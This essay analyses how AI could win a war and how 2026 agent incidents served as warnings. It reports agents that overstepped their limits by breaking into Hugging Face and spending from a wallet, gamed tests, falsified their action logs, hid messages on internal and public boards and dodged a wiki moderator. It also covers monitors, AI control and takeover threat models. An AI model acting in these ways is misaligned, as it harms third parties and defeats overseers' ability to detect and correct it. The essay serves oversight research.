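*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on deterrence. It argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could afford more than enough interceptors to stop them.

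Pimpale thinks AI could cut the leading country's military costs to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. That country could then launch large numbers of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He expects this would reduce deaths in a strike on a rival's nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands, and make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

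Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cut would be difficult. At two rocket companies, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the total cost would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold cut, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70–80%. He argues that a large cut is possible because much of this cost is engineering work or expensive parts whose price mostly reflects research. But he doesn't assume better robots, which makes the full tenfold cut harder to reach.

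A short lead wouldn't be enough for this plan either. The satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and rivals could see them being built. A rival six months behind would get the same cheap engineering six months later and could use it to build more missiles and decoys. Pimpale's scenario needs a lead that lasts for years, and he agrees that a country falling behind has to act before the gap becomes overwhelming.

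### Why a war might start early

Peace may break down if one side expects to become much weaker, even if no country or AI is able to win a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein analyses this with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why countries sometimes fight even though war destroys things that both sides want.

Humans and AI systems share a pot of resources. Humans would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the pot:

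humans expect from war: p × (1 − d)

AI expects from war: (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If humans have a 70% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of what the two sides are fighting over, humans can expect to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and the AI 24%. Any deal that gives humans between 56% and 76% of the original total, and the AI the rest, is therefore better for both sides than war.

An information failure can remove this range. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 60% instead of 30%, it will demand at least 48%. Humans still want 56%, so the two demands add up to 104%, which no deal can satisfy. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores can't be converted into chances of victory, humans and AI have never fought a war, and both sides might bluff.

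A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a pot that renews each year for three years. A war destroys 20% of the pot's value, and whoever wins one now keeps the rest for all three years. Humans have a 70% chance of winning this year, but only 10% from next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 1.68 pots to them (0.7 × 0.8 × 3). If they wait, the AI might give them the whole pot this year, but it could then demand at least 72% of each later pot, leaving humans with at most 1.56 pots in total (1 + 2 × 0.28). Both sides would do better than war if humans got 65% every year and the AI got 35%, but the AI has no way to guarantee that it will honour this split once it is stronger.

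A sudden shift in power is more likely to cause a war than a gradual one. Goldstein cites work by Fearon showing that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, because each year's loss is small. A sudden shift also leaves the weakening side less time to find allies or catch up. That side may attack while it still can, and the rising side may attack first because it expects this. Some disputes leave little room for compromise because a concession would weaken one side in every later dispute, as accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI.

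The model's main limitation is that it applies only while AI and humanity are roughly equal in power. Goldstein compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain. In a fast takeoff, this rough equality might last only a few weeks. And if a misaligned AI hides its strength and waits, as Karnofsky expects, people won't know about the danger and so can't start a preventive war.

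The logic fits rival governments better, since they already watch each other. In the same Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a country might attack because it believes a rival is about to develop AI that could disable its nuclear forces. Such a belief could start a war even if it were wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that a country would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the US or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is plainly going through an intelligence explosion. Clearer evidence of one would therefore help people respond to misaligned AI, but it could also make war between countries more likely.

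### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to keep anyone from racing ahead. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

The rivals would start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, they could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat exists by default, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the threat from causing a wider war, the researchers recommend that governments agree on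 what each step means, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

Sabotage could give rivals more time than it seems to. At the tenfold pace, a leader delayed by three months loses two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress, which is half its lead if it was six months ahead.

Governments might not believe the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. This is a strong objection to relying on bombs, but a weaker one to secret hacking, which needs fewer targets and carries less risk. Hacking may only delay a project, though, and a government can't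 be sure it has worked.

The threat also has to come early. Once a project has trained very capable AI and copied it to many places, wrecking one training run achieves little. A government that followed the proposal would therefore have to attack on weak evidence, and a developer that expected an attack would have a reason to hide its progress and spread out its computers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, avoids this problem by having the United States make itself more resilient and prepare countermeasures to AI-enabled attacks, whoever is ahead.

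### If rival countries' AI systems cooperate

Most of these arguments assume that each government controls its country's AI. If the AI systems running rival militaries cooperated with each other instead, as Cotra fears, AI could win even if no country had a lead. The US and China could have equally advanced AI, and each could believe the other was deterred, while the systems they relied on prepared to disarm them both.

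Nuclear weapons would protect people much less from an AI than from a rival government. The threat to destroy cities restrains governments because they need those cities and the people in them, whereas an AI needs its data centres and whatever keeps them running. Governments could threaten to destroy these instead, but each would have to be ready to bomb its own country as well as its rival's. The US nuclear arsenal would also protect an AI that secretly controlled an American company, because China couldn't attack its computers without risking nuclear retaliation.

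Fearon's case for deterrence doesn't cover AI systems that themselves threaten security. He says he has no considered view on them, and he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

Sabotage would become unreliable too. Governments would probably use AI to spy on and break into rival projects, and cooperating systems could falsely report that an attack had succeeded. They could also invent evidence of a coming attack to set the two countries against each other.

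But the AI systems would have bargaining problems too. Each might misjudge the others' strength or fear that another would improve faster and break the agreement. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could make joint decisions through online votes, pool money in digital currencies, and punish rule-breakers with cyberattacks. Copies of one model would probably cooperate more easily than systems from two countries, which have different training and few chances to communicate in secret. Governments could make cooperation harder by keeping those differences and limiting contact between military systems. This protection would be lost if one government stole the other's best model and put it in charge of its own defences.

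## What people would notice beforehand, and what could hide it

Before AI could win a war, people would probably see at least some of the five signs in the table, which are listed in the order they might appear. The delays are rough guesses, based where possible on what happened in 2026.

| Sign | Who would see it first | Delay before the public knows | What people might take it for |
|---|---|---|---|
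| AI takes over research inside companies | Company staff | Months, or for ever | An ordinary gain in productivity |
| Models do well on tests of dangerous abilities | Companies and testers with early access | Weeks to months | A quirk of the test |
| AI acts without permission | Security staff, or the victims | Days to months | A software fault, spam or a human hacker |
| Unusual military or industrial build-up | Workers, suppliers and satellite analysts | Weeks to months | Normal business, or a rival country's plans |
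| Open fighting | Everyone | Hours | An attack by a human enemy |

The order of the warning signs isn't fixed. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers while people were still doing much of the AI research.

Outsiders can see the automation of research only through what companies publish or let visitors measure. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that a company uses internally or don't specify which figures it must report. They suggest requiring companies to report the share of research contributions that AI produces, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and any incidents involving internal systems. Even good figures would be easy to misread, because a rapid rise in automation could precede either an intelligence explosion or a plateau.

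Capability tests are weak in a different way, because companies increasingly use AI to grade them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got past the access controls on a government website. An AI grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. In October, another AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

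A build-up of factories or weapons would be easier to see but hard to interpret, because companies would want many of the same robots and buildings as an AI preparing for war. Even the AI headquarters that Karnofsky imagines on Cold Takes could pass for ordinary human property.

Everyone would notice open fighting, but they might not know who had started it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Nobody knew whose agent it was until 20 July, even though OpenAI, the company responsible, had been in touch with Hugging Face since the 16th. Hostile governments would probably take longer to work out who was behind an attack.

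### From a note in May to a report in August

The Hugging Face attack grew out of activity that had begun two months earlier. OpenAI was training several models it didn't plan to release, and it intended many of the agents to work separately and offline. The agents found a way to leave notes for one another in an internal software library, which they came to use as a message board, and then found a way to reach the internet.

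OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI executives, gave the date as 7 May. The counts in the table start from 12 May.

| Event | Date | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first known note | 12 May | 0 |
| An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board | late May | about 14 |
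| A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue | 27 June | 46 |
| Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 60 |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in | 16 July | 65 |
| A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 19 July | 68 |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 20 July | 69 |
| OpenAI tells the public | 21 July | 70 |
| The public learns that the activity began in May | by 6 August | 86 |
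| OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports | 26 August | 106 |

It is hard to say when the company knew, because different people knew different things. The team that saw the message board in late May had also seen agents using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a security problem in early July didn't know about the board or didn't realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff who responded to the alert of 27 June traced it to agents using the board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. In July the agents' activity crashed the software library. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

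So for nearly eight weeks, some employees had evidence that could have justified stopping the tests, but the people in charge either hadn't seen it or had misjudged it. In the terms used earlier, the warning had arrived but wasn't yet convincing.

Better monitoring would have shortened the delay. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it later ran them on the records, it found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a short warning, but the actual one came eight days after the harm.

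Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which had developed the agents involved. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's article *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to detect the attack. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised the two companies were dealing with the same incident only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

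Outsiders learned the scale of the attack from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who had six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers looked mostly at 7–13 July and didn't examine the earlier activity in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so the independent account was still incomplete after 106 days.

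The 106-day delay did little damage because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, a delay that long would allow as much progress as almost three years does now.

### The agents on the German wiki

Other OpenAI agents were using a public website as a message board, and people outside the company discovered it first. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, agents began posting on 24 May on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. A volunteer moderator noticed after nine days, took the posts for spam and began deleting them. In mid-June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ.

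The public found out on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts. Two independent researchers had found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters) that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

Someone at OpenAI may have known much earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, and this happened when the main activity ended on 22 June, OpenAI knew 74 days before the public did. The company hasn't said when it learned of the activity. It explained, in a statement quoted in Engadget's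 *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had considered the wiki activity similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed.

That may well have been an honest judgement, but it shows how much depends on how a company classifies an incident. No US law required OpenAI to disclose this one. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't quite fit either category.

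OpenAI has since begun to publish reports of such incidents under a voluntary framework. By mid-October it had listed 19, most of them from May or June. Four were added that week. All four had happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent money from it.

### Ten days in Britain

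The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July and disclosed it much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was running a hacking test with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 25 July, agents began to act against real people and organisations. The institute noticed on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and told the public on 4 August, ten days after the activity began, according to Cyber Daily.

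The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed.

AISI was probably faster because it had no product to protect and only had to search a single test, while OpenAI had to search a whole research programme. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anyone reading the discussion could have mistaken it for an ordinary dispute between programmers.

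### Why the danger might stay hidden

Companies use their strongest systems internally before anyone else can, and they never release some of them. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking in July. If the model's agents had stayed inside the company's network, outsiders might not have learned that it existed.

A misaligned AI would also have a reason to behave well until it could win. People would shut it down or retrain it if it acted too early, but would run more copies and give it more access if it seemed useful and obedient. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and start fighting when they see a chance to join forces and win. A government that judged its safety by the number of attacks could feel secure until shortly before it fell. Karnofsky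 expects some AI systems to cause trouble in the meantime, but not enough to make people stop using AI.

The July attack followed this pattern on a small scale. For more than two days, agents on the message board tried various ways of cheating on their test. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. Once another agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly took part, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. This is decent evidence that AI agents can go from separate work to a joint attack within hours once success looks possible. But these agents wanted to pass a test, not to overthrow anyone, and they hadn't been secretly waiting for a chance to attack. They had planned openly on a board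 that OpenAI could have read.

The AIs in these incidents also had no reason to wait before misbehaving. Behaving well as a strategy makes sense only for an AI with a goal that outlasts its current task, and an agent that cares about passing a test gains nothing by behaving well until the test is over. We therefore can't tell from these incidents whether an AI with longer-term goals would be as careless.

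AI systems have already hidden things from people in small ways. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves notes about concealing mistakes, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In the Hugging Face attack, at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them minor. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but people would have read the same records.

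Test awareness makes good behaviour harder to interpret. The agents in the July attack looked up the published description of their test and reasoned at length about how the scorer worked. Most had found the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

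Leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and later ones may be better at it. If a new model breaks fewer rules in tests than the last one did, the results alone can't show whether its developer made it safer or it became better at recognising tests.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the best available way to tell the difference, but it may be getting less reliable. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. The monitors that would have caught the July attack depend on this reasoning.

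### Why the danger might show itself

An AI has reason to wait for a better opportunity only if it expects to still be running when the opportunity comes, and companies replace their models every few months. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of succeeding now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but there is only a 5% chance that its developer will still be running it by then. Waiting gives it a 2.5% chance overall, so it does better to act now, and it will probably fail where people can see it. Waiting makes more sense if the AI can pass its goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI doing AI research could do this, so automating research would remove one of the main reasons to expect early failures.

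Less capable systems may also misjudge their chances and act too soon. The 2026 incidents support this part of the optimistic case well, because agents from two companies broke rules in ways that people eventually discovered, long before any AI could win a war. The forecaster Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that he and his colleagues hadn't expected such blatant misbehaviour so early. Such misbehaviour gives more warning if it happens early.

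A large plot would also need many AI systems to keep it secret. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of revealing it. If the systems behave independently, the chance that at least one reveals the plot is 63% with 100 systems and over 99.99% with 1,000. But copies of a single model don't behave independently. If they all reason the same way, a thousand copies may be hardly more likely to reveal a plot than one.

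The agents in the July attack were somewhere in between. Some read the message board, decided the activity was unethical and left. A few tried to stop others from moving private data. But disagreement within a group of AI systems helps people only if the ones that disagree tell someone, and OpenAI found out from a security alert on 19 July, not from any of the agents that had refused.

Preparation leaves physical and digital traces. An AI that needed millions of robots would need thousands of workers and many suppliers, at least at first, and any of them could tell others what they saw. We can't learn from the incidents how well people would interpret such signs, because everything in them happened on computers. These signs would also offer the least protection against an AI that takes over existing weapons or persuades armed forces to stand down, because it would have little to build.

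The traces on the German wiki were public from the first day. Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more. Within hours of the Reuters report, a German researcher gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search for similar names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents.

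The agents had left plenty of clues. About half the accounts on the German wiki had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But Seetharaman and Satter report that the agents also discussed avoiding detection and using Tor, software that conceals where internet traffic comes from. A system that disguised itself more consistently would be much harder to find.

### What a warning looks like to different people

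People who agree on the facts of these incidents still disagree about whether they were warnings. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling the agents "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures what went wrong. OpenAI's findings give this view some support. In one training run, models were rewarded after getting around broken tools in ways their developers hadn't intended, which taught them to do it again. The attack might therefore have resulted from badly designed training rather than hostility.

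This is probably right about the cause, but it isn't very reassuring. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. An AI can begin gathering power without having had that goal from the start, and the computers it breaks into are just as compromised even if it was only trying to pass a test.

Moody quotes a more alarming conclusion from Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators. She thinks that another increase of this size in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. At the end of August, she expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months. She had read the records, but her forecast goes beyond what the July attack demonstrated. The agents had reached an OpenAI computer cluster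 with full administrator access, but OpenAI found them there.

Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the agents that somebody caught. OpenAI's list of misbehaviour from May and June was still growing in October, so it was incomplete in August and may still be. Lists from different companies also aren't comparable. Of the 24 incidents that METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may not behave any worse than others, since a company that looks harder for problems and publishes more will appear to have more of them.

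A fall in reported AI incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that training had improved, that companies had stopped publishing incidents, or that AI systems had learned what people look for. Outsiders could rule out the second explanation by inspecting the companies' records. To rule out the third, investigators would need a detection method that works even on a system that knows how earlier ones were caught.

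## How long an effective response takes

Responding to a dangerous AI development takes five steps. Someone has to report the danger, and the people in charge have to believe the report, decide on a response and carry it out. They usually have to get others to act too, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. In the spare-time formula, the first two steps delay the moment of convincing evidence, and the other three make up the response time.

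The table shows roughly how long each step took in 2026. The count starts on 12 May, when an OpenAI agent left the first known note on the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack.

| Step | Event | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| Report | OpenAI tells the public about the attack | 70 |
| Believe | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 120 |
| Decide | Six companies sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments | 140 |
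| Act | The companies' minimum safety standards are due | 264 |
| Get others to act | A bill on emergency shutdowns is still in a House committee | 198 |

The Accord may have had other causes, so the table is a guide to how fast institutions act rather than a history of a single response.

### Why people with good warning still react late

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She found that officials had plenty of evidence pointing to an attack ("signals"), but it was mixed with far more evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere ("noise"). The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack, when everyone knew what to look for.

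The later steps also went wrong. On 27 November, Washington warned Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that Japan might attack at any moment. Short prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that guards could protect them, which made them easier to bomb. He told Washington what he had done, and nobody corrected him. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell on the harbour, but an officer assumed they were American bombers.

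*Surprise Attack* (1982), by the political scientist Richard Betts, compares several cases, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. The victims usually had some warning, and Betts mainly blamed leaders who doubted it or put off acting on it, often for understandable reasons. Calling up an army is expensive and may provoke the enemy, and earlier alarms have often been false. So leaders wait for better evidence, which tends to come late. Israel had prepared for war in the spring of 1973, but no attack came. In October its leaders received a definite warning only about ten hours before the fighting began, although their plans assumed at least 48 hours to call up the reserves.

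The same reasons for delay apply to AI. Stopping a project costs its owner money and may help a rival, and there are already many alarms. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have done any harm. Suppose that one incident in 20,000 is a real warning, and that reviewers have a method that always catches it but also flags 1% of the others. They would get about 200 false alarms for each real one, and after the first hundred they would find it hard to treat the next as an emergency.

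Betts concluded that governments should expect to be slow and prepare forces that can survive a surprise. Such preparation can be very cheap. At a Senate hearing in September, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords on a Mexican water utility's control network. The attack failed because the utility had already changed its default passwords, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

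### The deadlines that now exist

Several US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the six companies that signed the Accord have agreed to dates for carrying it out.

| Rule | What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California, since January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days |
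| White House Accord | Hire an outside auditor | 93 days after signing |
| White House Accord | Have minimum standards in place | 124 days after signing |
| Illinois | Begin annual outside audits | about 18 months after signing |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the New York and California deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives the date of the first audits. The Accord's dates come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

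A company has to know about an incident before it can report it, even with a deadline as short as 72 hours. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its own agents, so a 72-hour rule would have saved no time. The long delay came earlier, while employees in different parts of the company each had some of the evidence, much as offices in Washington and Hawaii did before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

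A report is also only the first of the five steps. An official who receives one within 72 hours still needs a plan and the power to act.

Getting a rival country to act is probably the slowest step. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. A channel saves the hours or days officials would otherwise spend working out whom to call and whether to trust the message, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down. A binding agreement would take much longer. New START, the last big nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, took a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force, and that was quick because the two sides had been counting each other's missiles for decades.

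### What a warning shot would have to do

Many people who expect institutions to be slow hope that a warning shot will speed them up. One published framework lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The second column applies them to the Hugging Face attack.

| Condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| It happens | Yes |
| It comes while people can still respond | Probably |
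| It makes a strong impression | Weakly, since nobody was hurt |
| It is sudden | Partly, as the details came out over months |
| It surprises people | Yes, including some forecasters who expect fast progress |
| People blame AI for it | Yes, within days |
| It turns people against further AI development | Some people |
| Someone has a suitable response ready | Partly |

The damage an event does is a poor guide to how strong an impression it makes. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline reached only the company's billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers in the south-eastern US queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

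Blame and backlash are harder conditions to meet. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as scientists still argue about where COVID-19 came from. A severe cyberattack might also lead governments to demand more AI for defence. The framework's conclusion is that there may well be no warning shot that produces a suitable response.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They think a superintelligence wouldn't attack so clumsily that survivors had time to learn from it. So any disaster people survived would come from a much weaker AI, and they would probably draw a lesson about weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

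They also expect people to get used to bad behaviour by AIs, because each escape attempt will be only a little more competent than the last and so won't seem like news. They write that COVID gave governments an obvious reason to ban the riskiest research on viruses, whether or not a laboratory had caused the pandemic, but that such research continued largely unrestricted.

The best example Yudkowsky and Soares give suggests the opposite. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an opportunity. They infer that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one beforehand. They agree with the framework that the size of a shock may matter less than which plans are ready when it comes.

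### What the 2026 incidents changed

Governments and companies did a lot in the months around the incidents, but some of it would have happened anyway.

| Action | Date | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on government review of new models | early June | No, it came before the public knew of them |
| Illinois audit law | July | Very unlikely |
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 23 July | Yes, at least the timing |
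| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | 9 September | Yes |
| US–China incident channel | September | Unknown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | reported 28 September | Possibly |
| Lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack | 29 September | Yes |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Possibly |

The June order shows that the US government was already becoming more interested in reviewing models. A draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model, but the signed version gave it 30, after objections from industry, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, Fortune (2026) reported.

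The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest link to the incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu called it a response to the problem of an AI model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (quoted in Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Two days is very little time to draft a bill, so the sponsors had probably done much of the work before the disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

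However, the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, although Congress could easily correct the mistake by changing the bill's definitions. If Congress passed the bill, the department would then have 90 days to write the rules.

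The Senate inquiry came seven weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, when Hawley sent a letter citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By then outside investigators had described what the agents did, and the public had learned about the German wiki. Detailed evidence seems to have persuaded people more than news of the break-in alone, which is an argument for letting investigators in quickly.

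At the hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators, "These are our warning shots." Witnesses also discussed AI that improves itself, so at least some politicians heard about the larger danger as well as computer security. Nobody at the hearing had the power to make OpenAI do anything that week.

The Accord is harder to classify as a response to the incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The incidents may have made the companies more willing to sign. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the Accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, a preference unrelated to Hugging Face.

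OpenAI acted faster than any government. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, reportedly showing more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. We don't know whether it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if July had been uneventful.

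OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a company can believe its own tests, give up revenue and act within weeks, which counts against the idea that everyone ignores warnings. But the decision only delayed a release. OpenAI could still use the model for research, and its competitors kept developing theirs.

So far, the incidents have clearly caused an inquiry, a lawsuit and a bill, none of which yet limits what an AI company may build. Pessimists can fairly call this response weak and slow, but they were too pessimistic in expecting people to ignore such events or blame the wrong thing. The bill, the hearing and OpenAI's own reports all concern AI escaping human control.

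### An illustrative timetable

Suppose that a justified warning comes today, and that AI needs another four years of progress at the 2026 pace before it could win a war. The time this leaves depends on how the pace changes. At a steady pace it is 48 months. If the pace rises exponentially and reaches ten times the 2026 level after 18 months, the calculation is:

progress after t months = (18 ÷ ln 10) × (10^(t/18) − 1)

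This reaches 48 months' worth of progress in about 15 months. If the pace is ten times the 2026 level from the start, it takes just under five months.

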